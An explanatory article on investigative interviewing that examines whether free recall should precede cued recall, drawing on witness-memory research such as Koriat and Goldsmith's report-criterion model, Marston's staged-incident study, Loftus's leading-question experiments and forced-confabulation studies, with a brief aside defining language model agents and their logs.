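# Free recall before cued recall: how the order of questions affects witness accounts

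## Free recall, cued recall and how an account is scored

In an investigative interview, a police officer, social worker or psychologist asks someone who saw or suffered an event to describe it. In free recall, the witness responds to an open request in her own words, and the interviewer supplies no details. In cued recall, she answers questions that name a particular person, object, action or time. Most interviews need both, and the usual advice is to start with free recall.

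In an invented robbery, a man walks into a corner shop, shouts at the shopkeeper, takes notes from the till and leaves by the side door, while a customer watches from beside the fridges. An officer who follows the usual advice starts with "Tell me everything you remember." The customer says that a man came in shouting, grabbed some money and ran out at the side. When she has finished, the officer asks what the man was wearing, what he shouted and whether he had a knife. She says that he wore a dark jacket, repeats a few of his words and says she doesn't think he had a knife.

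Suppose the officer asks the same three questions first. The customer says "a dark jacket", gives the same few words, and says there was possibly a knife, but she isn't sure. The officer then asks her to tell him everything she remembers. She describes a man in a dark jacket who shouted, took the money and may have been holding a knife. She doesn't mention the side door, which he hadn't asked about. The officer cannot tell whether she saw a knife in the shop or got the idea from his question.

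### The rule and its two claims

The case for free recall before cued recall rests on two claims. The first is that a witness's initial account is less contaminated, because she cannot have picked up details from questions she has not yet heard. The second is that the two stages together yield more correct information in this order than in the reverse order. These claims need separate evidence, because an officer might get a less contaminated first account and still finish with no more correct details than a colleague who began with questions. The first account may also contain some contamination, since the witness may have talked to someone else at the scene, or answered an emergency operator's questions, before the officer arrived.

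Official guidance follows this rule. The UK Government's *Achieving Best Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (2023) divides the interview into rapport, free narrative, questioning and closure, and asks interviewers not to interrupt the narrative and to save their questions for later. *Achieving Best Evidence from Victims and Witnesses* (Farrugia and Maras, 2023) traces this sequence to a 1992 British memorandum on interviewing children. Fisher and Geiselman's Cognitive Interview adds memory aids to a similar progression. For child witnesses, the Department of Justice Canada's *Child forensic interviewing* describes an evidence-based interview as a narrative, then a break, then questions about anything specific that the child left out. In practice, however, only about one question in ten is open-ended, even though many interviewers believe they are asking such questions, according to the Australian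 Psychological Society's *Investigative interviewing*, an article for practitioners.

Both claims depend on how remembering works, which can be described with four terms. Encoding is forming a memory during the event, and it suffers when the light is poor or the person is attending to something else. Storage is keeping that memory over time, during which it weakens and newer memories interfere with it. Retrieval is bringing the memory back to mind. A retrieval cue is anything that prompts retrieval, such as a word, a place or a mood, and it works best when it matches what the person encoded.

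In free recall the witness has to find most of her cues herself, whereas in cued recall the questioner supplies them. Who provides the cue can affect how well she remembers. Dando, Dando and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Witnesses and Victims to Invoke Episodic Retrieval Mode*, report better recall when witnesses rebuilt the setting of an event with their own cues than when an interviewer guided them through it. Cues also change from one occasion to the next. Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, use this to explain why a witness can report a detail on Monday, then miss it on Friday and report a different one. A detail missing from the free account may therefore still be in memory, which is why interviewers follow it with questions.

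### From the open invitation to the leading question

Questions differ in how much of the answer they leave to the witness. "Tell me what happened" leaves nearly all of it, as do follow-ups such as "What happened next?" The National Children's Advocacy Center's *Interviewer Question Types* (2016) calls these narrative invitations. It also describes a somewhat narrower prompt, the focused narrative request, which asks a child to talk about a person, place, object, activity or time that has already come up. In the shop case this might be "You said he was shouting. Tell me about that."

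Questions with "what", "where", "who" or "when" narrow the focus further. "What was he wearing?" fixes the subject, but the witness must still produce the answer from memory. Farrugia and Maras note that such questions tend to bring shorter replies but are useful for clarifying points that matter to an investigation. A forced-choice question ("Was the jacket black or blue?") offers a short list, which may not include the true answer. A yes/no question requires even less of the witness, who only has to recognise whether the suggested detail is right. The Australian Psychological Society does not count this as recall. Farrugia and Maras would keep these closed questions for the end of the interview, partly because witnesses may guess and partly because the questions may contaminate any later account.

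A leading question suggests its answer or presupposes a fact that the witness has not mentioned. The UK Government gives "You did see the gun, didn't you?" as an example of the most suggestive form. Any wording can lead, although people often place leading questions at the far end of the range, after yes/no questions. "Tell me about the knife" is an open request, but it is leading if the witness has not mentioned a knife.

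Authors draw the boundaries differently, which makes the research somewhat confusing to read. The Australian article does not class "tell me everything about what Tom was wearing" as open-ended, because the question dictates what the person must recall. The British guidance recommends "Describe" as a typical way to begin an open question. The National Children's Advocacy Center says that focused narrative requests draw on free recall, yet a request for more about a particular man is cued recall if the test is whether the questioner names something. A finding that "open questions" produce better answers may therefore refer to the first invitation, later prompts on a single topic, or both.

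Sources differ on even the standard examples of leading questions. *Eyewitness Evidence*, an NCJRS training manual for US police, lists "Was the car red?" as a leading question. Farrugia and Maras would allow "Was his hat red?" as a last resort if the witness had already mentioned a hat.

### Type and position

A question's type is its wording and how much freedom it gives the witness in answering. Its position is where it comes in the interview, which determines what the witness has already heard and said. "What was he wearing?" is the same type of question in both versions of the shop interview, but it comes at a different point in each. Although the advice to begin with free recall is about position, much of the evidence people cite for it is about type.

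*Witnesses' own words and open questioning*, from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, recommends letting witnesses use their own words. The recommendation is based on ten laboratory studies of open and closed question formats, in which open formats tended to produce more information and more accurate information. The College rates this evidence as moderate. It is a good reason to ask open questions, but it doesn't establish whether an open question loses its value after six closed ones.

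Studies that use both kinds of recall often cannot settle this either, because they always run the stages in the same order. In *Eyewitness testimony by individuals who stammer*, Maras, Park and colleagues (2025) showed 67 adults a two-minute film of a fight and interviewed them about it, with free recall first and prompts about particular people and actions second. The free accounts were 93% accurate and the cued answers 79% to 83%. The type of question may not be the only cause of this gap, because the cued stage also came later, and before the free stage the interviewers had asked participants to report only details they were confident about. The scoring adds another difference. The coders generally counted a detail once, at its first mention, so the cued score mostly covers details the witness had not already given, and these may well be the harder ones.

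The field study *The effects of alcohol and co-witness information on memory reports* used the same fixed order, with free recall before twelve questions. Four of the questions were about details on which another witness, shown on video, had given the participants false information. Comparing the two stages of that study would not separate the effect of the type of recall from the effects of order and subject matter.

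To test the effect of order alone, an experimenter has to keep the questions the same and swap the free recall and cued recall stages. Order could plausibly make a difference. The UK Government argues that a witness who is asked several narrow questions at the start learns to give short answers, and keeps giving them when the interviewer later wants a long one.

However, a question's type and position are not fully independent. As the British guidance points out, whether a question is leading depends partly on what the witness has already said. "What did the knife look like?" is leading if it opens the interview, but is a follow-up once the customer has described a knife in her own words. Taking the free account first therefore makes some questions safe to ask.

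### Completeness and accuracy

Researchers judge an account on two measures:

Completeness = correct details reported ÷ all the details that the witness could have reported

Accuracy = correct details reported ÷ all the details that the witness did report, right or wrong

Stanley and Benjamin compare the two measures to the courtroom oath, with completeness as "the whole truth" and accuracy as "nothing but the truth". To apply both measures to the shop robbery, suppose that the event contains 50 scorable details (all figures in this example are invented). In free recall, the customer gives 12 correct details and 1 wrong one. The officer then asks 40 questions, and she answers 24 correctly, gets 12 wrong and says "don't know" to 4. Nine of the 24 correct answers repeat details she gave in free recall.

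| Stage (invented figures) | Correct | Wrong | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 12 | 1 | 12/50 = 24% | 12/13 = 92% |
| Forty questions | 24 | 12 | 24/50 = 48% | 24/36 = 67% |
| Both stages, without repeats | 27 | 13 | 27/50 = 54% | 27/40 = 67.5% |

The last row combines the 12 correct details from free recall with the 15 correct answers that were new, on the assumption that her one early mistake is not repeated among the 12 wrong answers. The four "don't know" replies do not directly lower either measure, since they add nothing to the report.

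Completeness rises from 24% to 54% while accuracy falls from 92% to 67.5% because the two measures have different denominators. Completeness is always out of 50, so every new correct detail raises it and mistakes don't lower it. Accuracy is the share of reported details that are correct, so it falls when the new details are, as a group, less accurate than the earlier ones. When questioned, the witness added 15 correct details and 12 wrong ones, so the new details were only 56% accurate.

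Accuracy and completeness can differ because the witness is free to withhold an answer. Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith (2005), in *Eyewitness Recall and Testimony*, explain that people set a report criterion, the level of confidence they need in a remembered detail before they will report it. Suppose the officer presses the customer on her four "don't know" replies and she guesses, getting one right and three wrong. The question stage then has 25 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. Its completeness rises to 50% and its accuracy falls to 62.5%, although her memory has not changed. If the scorer now counts only the forty details that the officer asked about, both measures are 25 out of 40. Pansky and colleagues make this point about any test that forces an answer to every item.

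These figures cannot show whether the order of the stages matters. Testing that would require a comparable witness to the same event to answer the forty questions first and then give her free account. If early questions contaminate a free account, hers should contain more than the one mistake found above. If the usual order also yields more information overall, her two stages together should produce fewer than 27 correct details. Her free account alone could easily contain more than 12, because the questions may have reminded her of things. That would not count against the rule, since the fair comparison for yield is between whole interviews.

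This scoring assumes that scorers can agree on what counts as a detail. Maras and colleagues had coders break each account into the smallest possible pieces. A witness who said that a female came over wearing a blue jumper earned three correct points, for the female, her approach and the jumper, and one incorrect point, because the jumper was burgundy. The coders also marked events recalled in the wrong order as incorrect and left out impressions, such as how aggressive someone looked. Two people who scored the same twelve transcripts agreed almost perfectly.

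Details can differ in value even when they are scored consistently. Stanley and Benjamin ask whether mentioning a blue sky should count as much as a crucial fact, and whether a witness who says "pants" and later "jeans" has repeated herself or added something. They also note that a witness can sometimes deduce one detail from another. Maras and colleagues measured completeness as the number of correct details rather than as a share of a total. This works as long as everyone has watched the same film, but it gives no basis for comparing accounts of different events.

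Both formulas also require a record of what really happened. Experimenters have one because they made or chose the film. An officer investigating a real robbery usually has no such record, so can seldom work out either figure for a witness.

A record often does exist for one other kind of respondent, the language model agent. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text of its own. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor or browser. Its context is the text it can read when it produces its next answer, including earlier questions and answers. Its log is the stored record of its actions and messages, and a person can check the agent's report against it.

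## Why free accounts are more accurate and less complete

In the invented scores for the shop robbery, the customer's free account was much more accurate but much less complete than her answers to questions. Researchers have found the same pattern in real witnesses for over a century. Loftus (1975), in *Eyewitness Testimony*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, cites studies from 1909 to 1972 in which questioning produced more complete but less accurate accounts than narrative did. The most likely reason is that a witness telling the story her own way can leave out anything she is unsure of, whereas a direct question puts some pressure on her to answer.

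### How a witness decides what to report

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, divide reporting a memory into three steps. Suppose the officer asks the customer what colour the man's jacket was. Her memory first produces a candidate answer, say navy. She then assesses how likely that answer is to be right. Finally, she says "navy" only if her confidence meets her report criterion, the minimum she requires before giving an answer. Otherwise she says that she doesn't know.

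The customer sets her criterion according to what she stands to gain from a right answer and lose from a wrong one. She will probably set it higher for a police statement than for a chat with a neighbour. The model covers only what a person does once a candidate has come to mind, not how the memory search works, so Koriat and Goldsmith apply it to both recall and recognition. In free recall, the customer goes through the same steps for one candidate after another, and the officer hears only the ones that meet her criterion.

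Suppose that five details come to her mind, with these levels of confidence:

| Candidate detail (invented) | Confidence |
|---|---|
| He took money from the till | 0.95 |
| He was shouting | 0.90 |
| He left by the side door | 0.70 |
| His jacket was navy | 0.40 |
| His shoes were white | 0.30 |

Suppose also that her confidence matches her chance of being right, so that 70% of the details she holds with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. With a criterion of 0.6, she reports the first three. On average, 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.70 = 2.55 of these will be correct, so her expected accuracy is 2.55/3, or 85%. If she reports all five from the same memory, the expected number of correct details rises to 3.25 and her expected accuracy falls to 3.25/5, or 65%. If these five are also the only details she could have reported, her expected completeness rises from 51% to 65%.

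A stricter criterion raises accuracy and lowers completeness. At a criterion of 0.8, she reports only the money and the shouting, so her expected accuracy is 92.5% and her completeness is 37%.

Koriat and Goldsmith simulated this trade-off for a person whose candidates are spread evenly over the whole range of confidence, from 0 to 1, and whose confidence again matches her chance of being right. If confidence can take any value in that range, the result takes two short formulas. With a criterion of *c*, she reports a share 1 − *c* of her candidates. Their confidence runs evenly from *c* to 1, so it averages (1 + *c*)/2, and therefore:

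Accuracy = (1 + *c*)/2

Completeness = (1 − *c*) × (1 + *c*)/2 = (1 − *c*²)/2

A person who answers everything (*c* = 0) scores 50% on both measures. Raising the criterion to 0.5 increases accuracy by 25 percentage points, to 75%, and lowers completeness by 12.5 points, to 37.5%. Raising it again to 0.9 increases accuracy by another 20 points, to 95%, but lowers completeness by 28 points, to 9.5%. Each point of accuracy gained therefore takes away more completeness as the criterion rises. Koriat and Goldsmith saw something similar in their earlier data. Letting people skip questions raised accuracy by 19 points and lowered completeness by about 3, which was not a significant loss. When they then gave people a much stronger reason to avoid mistakes, accuracy rose by another 15 points and completeness fell by 13.

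How much accuracy a witness gains by withholding answers depends on how well she can tell her right answers from her wrong ones, which psychologists call resolution. A witness who gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time judges her memory accurately as a whole, but her confidence doesn't help her decide which answers to withhold. If her confidence varies but is unrelated to whether she is right, she will withhold right and wrong answers in equal proportion, making her account shorter but no more accurate. A witness with perfect resolution withholds only her mistakes. Koriat and Goldsmith point out that such a witness could have a very poor memory and still give a perfectly accurate account, because she would volunteer only the few details she had right.

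### Choosing how precise to be

A witness can avoid a mistake by withholding a detail or by being vaguer about it. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the model to cover grain size, meaning how precise or general an answer is. The customer might have a confidence of 0.3 that the man was six foot two, but 0.9 that he was tall. With a criterion of 0.6, she can say "tall" but can't give his height in feet and inches. In Pansky and colleagues' version, a witness whose confidence in a precise answer is below the criterion either gives a coarser answer or withholds the detail.

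Witnesses choose how precise to be in a free account, which complicates comparisons between free and cued recall. A witness may say only that a man was "tall". An officer who asks "How tall was he, in feet and inches?" takes away some of that choice, and she may give a wrong figure, though both answers could come from the same memory. If a scorer gives one point for "tall" and one point for a correct height, the vaguer answer earns the same credit. Some of the free account's advantage in accuracy may therefore come from vagueness, which neither of the two standard measures captures.

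### Separating the freedom to withhold from the type of test

Koriat and Goldsmith began with an apparent contradiction between two areas of research. Eyewitness researchers trusted free recall and worried that recognition tests and directed questions would contaminate memory. Researchers who studied memory for word lists had long found that people did better on recognition tests than on recall. The two groups disagreed partly because they used different measures. The list researchers counted how much people remembered, while the eyewitness researchers cared more about how much of it was right. But the usual tests also differ in two ways at once. In free recall, people produce their own answers and can leave things out, whereas in a typical recognition test they choose from a list and must answer every item.

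In three experiments published in 1994, Koriat and Goldsmith had some participants produce answers and others select them. In each format, some people could skip items and others had to answer everything. People who selected their answers got more right overall, but when both groups could skip items, the accuracy of recall and recognition was virtually identical. Compared with having to answer everything, being free to skip improved accuracy by 61% to 89% for recall and by 15% to 38% for recognition. In these experiments, then, free recall was accurate because people could skip items, not because they produced their own answers.

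In their 1996 paper, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students a general-knowledge test of 60 questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. About half the students had to supply the answers, and the rest chose from five options. In the first phase, they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate how likely each answer was to be right. In the second phase, they took the same test again but could skip any question. Some students gained one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, while the others gained one for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong answer.

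| Format | Correct when answering everything | One-shekel penalty: accuracy | One-shekel penalty: completeness | Ten-shekel penalty: accuracy | Ten-shekel penalty: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing an answer | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Choosing an answer | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

The larger penalty raised accuracy in both formats, but it also seems to have reduced completeness. The students who faced it had happened to do better in the first phase. After adjusting for this, Koriat and Goldsmith put completeness at 39.1% under the larger penalty and 44.6% under the smaller one, averaged over the two formats. Without the adjustment, the difference was very small.

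The first-phase ratings show that the students tended to leave out answers they were less confident in. Answers they later volunteered had an average confidence of 0.89, compared with 0.29 for those they withheld. For students who produced their own answers, confidence had a correlation of 0.97 with volunteering an answer and 0.87 with being right, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. They relied on their confidence somewhat more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had nothing better to go on.

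This is good evidence that people withhold answers in the way the model proposes, but the students were answering quiz questions rather than remembering an event, and witnesses do not lose money for mistakes. Researchers also disagree somewhat about how best to model the decision mathematically. Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to respond. Koriat and Goldsmith argued that its usual methods do not suit tests in which people can decline to answer. *No Special K!* (2007) proposes a version for such tests, in which the two things a person tells apart are her own right and wrong answers. Both approaches separate how well a person can judge her own memory from how willing she is to answer.

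Studies of witnesses are at least consistent with the model. Pansky and colleagues describe a study where the number of correct statements about a past event fell from 15 after one day to 5.5 after four weeks, while accuracy went from 89% to 84%. In another study, accuracy was 95% a week after a staged event and 93% two years later. This could happen if people notice that a memory has become weak and stop reporting it. But accuracy did fall over time in other studies. Pansky and colleagues suspect that the difference between studies is partly due to how much control participants had over what they reported.

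According to the same review, confidence can be misplaced because people tend to trust an answer that comes to mind easily. In one experiment, participants read a list of words before a general-knowledge test, and some of the words were plausible but wrong answers to the questions. These wrong answers then came to mind faster, and participants felt more confident in them. Being free to withhold answers therefore protects a witness's account only against mistakes that she doubts.

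### What witnesses got right and wrong

In a lecture, the German psychologist William Stern, one of the first people to study testimony experimentally, put errors at 5–10% in a narrative and 25–30% under questioning. These are round figures, and later experiments give more detail.

Marston (1924), in *Studies in Testimony*, tested 18 lawyers attending his lectures on legal psychology in Washington. He staged an ordinary incident because he thought the staged violence of earlier experiments disturbed normal memory. During a lecture, a young man knocked at the door, handed over an envelope, exchanged a few words with Marston and left. The young man carried three coloured books under one arm, and while Marston pretended to read the message, he opened a long pocket-knife and scraped at the thumb of his glove. The lawyers did not know this was an experiment until it was over. They then wrote down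 what they had seen, first without questions and then in answer to two sets of questions.

Marston designed the first set to resemble direct examination, in which a lawyer questions his own witness and may not lead him. The second set resembled cross-examination by the other side and included several deliberately misleading suggestions. The first three columns of figures below show his averages. The last two convert them into approximate numbers of points (a point is one observable detail).

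| Part of the test | Points available | Completeness | Accuracy | Correct points | Wrong points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free narration | 147 | 23.2% | 94.05% | 34 | 2 |
| Direct examination | 120 | 31.2% | 83.2% | 37 | 8 |
| Cross-examination | 107 | 28.7% | 75.7% | 31 | 10 |

Questioning had a considerably higher completeness percentage than narration, largely because the questions covered fewer details, so Marston divided by 120 or 107 instead of 147. Direct examination produced only about three more correct points than the narrative, with more than three times as many errors, and cross-examination produced fewer correct points than the narrative. Out of the full 147 details, the answers in direct examination would have been about 25% complete.

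Marston scored each part separately, and most of the points available under questioning were also available in the narrative. His averages therefore don't show how many of the 37 correct points from questioning were new. Questioning may have added very little to the narrative, or the two stages together may have given a much fuller account than either did alone.

The two sets of questions also differed in how open they were. The direct examination had 10 questions, with an average of 12 available points each, while the cross-examination had 40, with an average of fewer than three. A question with a dozen possible details in its answer is still quite open, so direct examination probably falls between free recall and the narrow questions people usually compare with free recall. Accuracy was lowest with the narrowest questions, but these also contained misleading suggestions.

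Marston measured guessing with an index he called caution. He took the points a witness failed to get right when questioned and calculated the percentage that the witness had answered with "I don't know" or left blank. Someone with six wrong answers and four "don't knows" would score 40%. The lawyers averaged 40.1% in direct examination and 51.8% in cross-examination. So in direct examination, about three out of five failures were wrong answers that the witness could have avoided by declining to answer. Marston admits that the index misses lucky guesses, which look the same as knowledge.

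The cross-examination figures are a little surprising under Koriat and Goldsmith's model. The lawyers were more cautious than in direct examination, which should have made their answers more accurate, but accuracy fell. The answers that came to mind must have been worse, either because the details were harder or because the misleading questions had supplied wrong ones. Marston thought accuracy would have fallen further if the lawyers had been less careful.

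An experiment by Lipton in 1977 found a wider gap. *Interviewing* (Tanford, 2001), a guide for law students, reports that people who described an event in narrative form were 91% accurate but recalled only 21% of the details, while people who answered specific questions were 56% accurate and recalled 75%. The 75% includes wrong answers. If 56% of those answers were correct, people who were questioned correctly recalled 42% of the details (0.56 × 75%), which is still about twice as much as those who gave narratives.

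Together, the findings of Stern, Marston and Lipton leave little doubt that the pattern is real, but its size varies a good deal. Narratives were usually over 90% accurate, whereas accuracy under questioning ranged from 56% in Lipton's experiment to 83% in Marston's direct examination. The events and questions differed each time, so no single figure represents the accuracy of cued recall in general.

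### Harder details or worse questions?

Loftus concluded from the older studies that people are less accurate when they have to answer specific questions. This is true of the answers as a group, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the questions made the witnesses' memories worse. An interviewer asks about details that witnesses would have left out of a free account because they were unsure of them, so the gap in accuracy may come from which details are reported.

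The five candidates from the shop show how large this effect could be. The customer volunteers three details, with an expected accuracy of 85%. The officer then asks about the jacket and the shoes, and she gives her best answer to both. The expected accuracy of these answers is (0.40 + 0.30)/2, or 35%. That is 50 points lower than her free account, although the questions have not altered her memory or misled her. If the officer had asked about all five details, her answers would have been 65% accurate. If he had asked only about the three she had already mentioned, they would have been 85% accurate, the same as her free account. The score for cued recall therefore depends heavily on what the interviewer asks. The same problem affects the film study by Maras and colleagues, in which the cued score mostly covered details left over from the free accounts.

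A witness may have no memory of some details on an experimenter's list. None of the lawyers in Marston's study noticed the knife, even though it was long, had a green handle and was the most important object in his imagined murder trial. Omitting such a detail makes a narrative slightly less complete but no less accurate. A lawyer asked to describe the knife could only have declined or guessed.

An experimenter can deal with this by comparing question types on details of similar difficulty, as Marquis, Marshall and Oskamp did in 1972 when they varied both the difficulty of the items and the form of the questions. If the gap in accuracy came entirely from hard details, it should disappear when a narrative and a set of questions cover equally easy ones. If it remained, the questions themselves would be causing some of the errors. Loftus includes their experiment among those that found questioning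 to produce fuller and less accurate accounts overall, but an overall result cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

A result from the same three researchers a year earlier suggests that the choice of details matters. According to Tanford, their witnesses were 98% accurate about the most important matters in the event. That is higher than the average for Marston's free narratives, which covered details of every kind. The comparison supports the objection only loosely, because the events were different and Tanford does not give separate figures for narrative and answers to questions.

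Firmer support comes from free recall itself, where errors tend to cluster towards the end. In the word-list method that Pansky and colleagues describe, people study words such as "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sew", and many later recall "needle", which was not on the list. Roediger and McDermott, whose 1995 experiments made the method popular, found that these false words usually came late in a person's recall. Koriat and Goldsmith cite a related finding from other laboratories that people told to be less inhibited recalled additional items, most of them wrong.

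In the model, people start with whatever comes to mind easily and feels certain. As that runs out, they either stop or lower their criterion and report weaker memories. Accuracy can therefore fall during a free account even when nobody asks questions. If answers to later questions are less accurate than the free account, some of the drop might have occurred even if the interviewer had only asked "Is there anything else?" An interviewer might also reasonably put less weight on a detail that a witness adds after a long search than on one she gave straight away.

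The wording of a question can also produce errors on its own, so the choice of details cannot account for everything. Loftus showed 100 students a short film of a car accident and then gave them a questionnaire. For half of them, the critical questions began "Did you see the...", as in "Did you see the broken headlight?" For the other half, they began "Did you see a...". When the object had not been in the film, 15% of the first group said they had seen it, against 7% of the second. The second group was also more likely to answer "don't know". Both groups had watched the same film and answered about the same objects, so the difference must come from the wording. However, this 8-point difference is much smaller than the gap between narrative and questions in Lipton's experiment.

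The accuracy gap therefore has several likely causes. Witnesses withhold doubtful details when they are free to do so, interviewers ask about things that witnesses find harder to remember, and some questions suggest wrong answers. The first two seem to explain much of the gap, but none of these experiments measures how much each contributes in an interview about a real event.

### What the gap says about order

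These findings don't establish that free recall should come first. Lipton's experiment, as Tanford describes it, compared people who gave a narrative with people who answered questions, so it didn't test whether early questions affect a later narrative. Loftus's question, "Did you see the broken headlight?", might directly produce just as many false answers at the end of an interview as at the beginning.

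Order matters only if an early question changes what the witness says in her later free account. Under the model, this could happen in four ways. If the officer begins by asking whether the man had a knife, his question could supply a candidate that would not otherwise have come to the customer's mind. It could also make a vague impression of a knife come back more easily the next time, so that she feels surer of it than she should. A series of questions might lower her criterion by getting her used to answering when she is in doubt. It might also stop good candidates from coming to mind, such as the side door that the officer never mentioned. The first three effects would make her free account less accurate, and the last would make it less complete.

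## How early questions put details into a later account

An officer who opens with "What did the knife look like?" makes it awkward for the customer to say there was no knife, because the question only makes sense if the man at the till had one. If she doesn't object, she will probably picture him with a knife in his hand so that she has something to describe. When the officer later asks for the whole story, she may recall that picture and mistake it for something she saw.

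In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), Loftus proposed much the same process and tested it in four experiments with 490 people. When she had earlier compared "Did you see the..." with "Did you see a...", she measured answers to the leading question itself. In the four new experiments, she measured answers to a different question, asked a few minutes or a week later.

### Adding an object to the scene

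In the first experiment, 150 students watched a film, less than a minute long, in which a car ran a stop sign and caused a five-car collision. They then answered ten questions. For half of them, the first question was how fast the car was going "when it ran the stop sign". For the other half, it was how fast the car was going "when it turned right". The last question, the same for everyone, was whether they had seen a stop sign for that car. Of the students whose first question had mentioned the sign, 53% said yes, compared with 35% of the others.

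The film did contain a stop sign, so the early question made the students more accurate. Loftus thought the question may have strengthened a weak memory of the sign. Alternatively, the students may have pictured the junction to judge the car's speed, included a stop sign because the question mentioned one, and later remembered the picture. She called this second explanation the construction hypothesis. If it is right, a question should also be able to make people remember an object that was never there. Strengthening could not explain that, because there would be no memory of the object to strengthen.

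Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car crash, then asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and asked others the same question with "hit". A week later, the people who had heard "smashed" were more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. In a related experiment with 45 people, the average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed" and 34.0 mph for "hit". The wording may have had more influence because people seem to have remembered little about the speed. Loftus reports that estimates averaged 37.7 mph for a staged crash at 20 mph, which was higher than the estimate for one of the crashes at 40 mph.

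"Smashed" is an exaggeration at worst, so Loftus next asked questions that assumed something plainly false. She showed 150 students a videotape of a car accident and asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road". There was no barn in the videotape, and the other half got the same question without any mention of one. A week later, 13 of the 75 students in the first group (17.3%) said they had seen a barn, compared with 2 of the 75 in the second (2.7%).

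A question can also change the number a witness later reports. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Afterwards, in a questionnaire, Loftus asked half of them whether the leader of "the four demonstrators" was male, and asked the other half about "the twelve demonstrators". When she asked them a week later how many demonstrators they had seen, the average answer was 6.40 after the "four" question and 8.85 after the "twelve" question, which was closer to the true number. Some students might have just repeated the number from the questionnaire, but only 10% of each group gave exactly that number. Without them, the averages were 6.67 and 8.50, still a significant difference. Loftus didn't include a group whose question gave no number, so the result doesn't show how far each question moved the answers.

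### Asking about an object and presupposing it

The barn result may have a simpler explanation. A student might hear "barn" a second time, recall that someone had mentioned a barn before, and decide that she must have seen it. If so, mentioning an object would be enough to put it into a later account, and an officer would contaminate a witness's memory just by asking whether the man had a knife.

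Loftus tested this with another 150 students, who watched a three-minute film that ends with a car hitting a baby carriage pushed by a man. One group answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another group answered questions that assumed these things were in the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A control group got neither set of questions. All three groups also answered 40 harmless questions, which made the false ones harder to notice. A week later, everyone answered the five direct questions. The table gives the percentage who said yes.

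| Absent item | Control group | Earlier direct question | Earlier presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the start | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Centre line on the road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

Presupposing an item more than tripled the average rate of false reports. With direct questions, the rate was nearly double the control group's and higher for all five items, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. "Did he have a knife?" is a direct question, so asking it early probably carries some risk, though a smaller and much less certain one than asking what the knife looked like.

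All four experiments measured cued recall, because the final question always named the object or quantity of interest. They are therefore limited evidence about the order of an interview. A student who agreed that she saw a barn might not have mentioned one if Loftus had asked her to describe the film. A false detail can contaminate a free account only if it comes to mind without another prompt, and presumably fewer would do so.

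### Mistaking where a detail came from

The customer may remember a knife because she saw it, heard another shopper mention it, heard it in the officer's question or imagined it while trying to answer. Source monitoring is the process of judging which of these sources a memory came from. Marcia Johnson, the psychologist who did most to develop the idea, and her colleagues argued that memories don't reliably record their source and that people work it out from what a memory is like. Memories of things seen tend to have more colour, detail and sense of place, while memories of things imagined often include some trace of the effort of imagining them.

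This usually works well enough, but a leading question makes it harder. The customer imagines the knife in the same shop, with the same man and in the same few minutes as everything she really saw. The picture may be vivid, and because a sensible question from a police officer prompted it, she has little reason to note that she imagined it. If she later remembers the picture but not the question, she can no longer tell that it is false.

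Errors of this kind produce much of what psychologists call the misinformation effect, in which a later account includes false details that the person encountered after the event. These details can come from questions, newspapers, other witnesses or written summaries. Experimenters often use summaries because they are easy to control. Questions are particularly effective at introducing false details, though, because people concentrate on what they are asked, such as the speed of a sports car, and don't check what the question presupposes, such as the presence of a barn.

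A source error can bring a wrong detail above the customer's report criterion by raising her confidence in it. Suppose she has a vague idea that the man had something in his hand, and thinks there is a 0.2 chance it was a knife. Her criterion is 0.6, so she doesn't mention a knife. After describing one to the officer, she can picture it clearly and feels 0.7 sure. Her confidence is now above the same criterion, so telling her to report only what she is sure of might not help at that point.

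### Answers that witnesses make up

In Loftus's experiments, the question supplied the false detail. A witness can also supply one herself if the interviewer won't accept "I don't know". Suppose the officer insists that the customer describe the knife, though she never saw one. If she says it was a kitchen knife with a black handle, she has added invented details to the officer's suggestion that there was a knife.

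Maria Zaragoza and her colleagues have studied this in experiments on forced fabrication, also called forced confabulation. They show people a film clip and then ask about things that never happened in it. In one experiment, a character falls off a chair, and the interviewer asks where he was bleeding, although the clip shows no blood. The interviewer tells participants to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and presses anyone who hesitates. Many resist at first, and people in comparison groups who are allowed to decline seldom make anything up. So most people who invent an answer know at the time that they are making it up.

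Even so, when another interviewer later asks participants what they saw in the film, they claim to remember some of the details they invented. This is harder to explain than the barn result, because no interviewer supplied the detail. The most likely explanation is again an error in source monitoring. To say where the man was bleeding, a participant has to picture the wound, and she will picture one that fits her own idea of the scene. After a week or more, she may remember the bleeding knee better than she remembers the interviewer pressing her for an answer.

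The effect is stronger when the interviewer confirms the invention, for example by saying "That's right". False memories of a single invented detail can appear within a week, while those of invented events with several parts seem to take longer. Zaragoza's group has also found such inventions in free accounts given weeks later, even though nobody had mentioned them since. This is more direct evidence about the order of an interview than Loftus's yes/no questions provide. Still, people remember only some of their inventions as real, and an experimenter can demand answers to impossible questions more crudely than most officers would.

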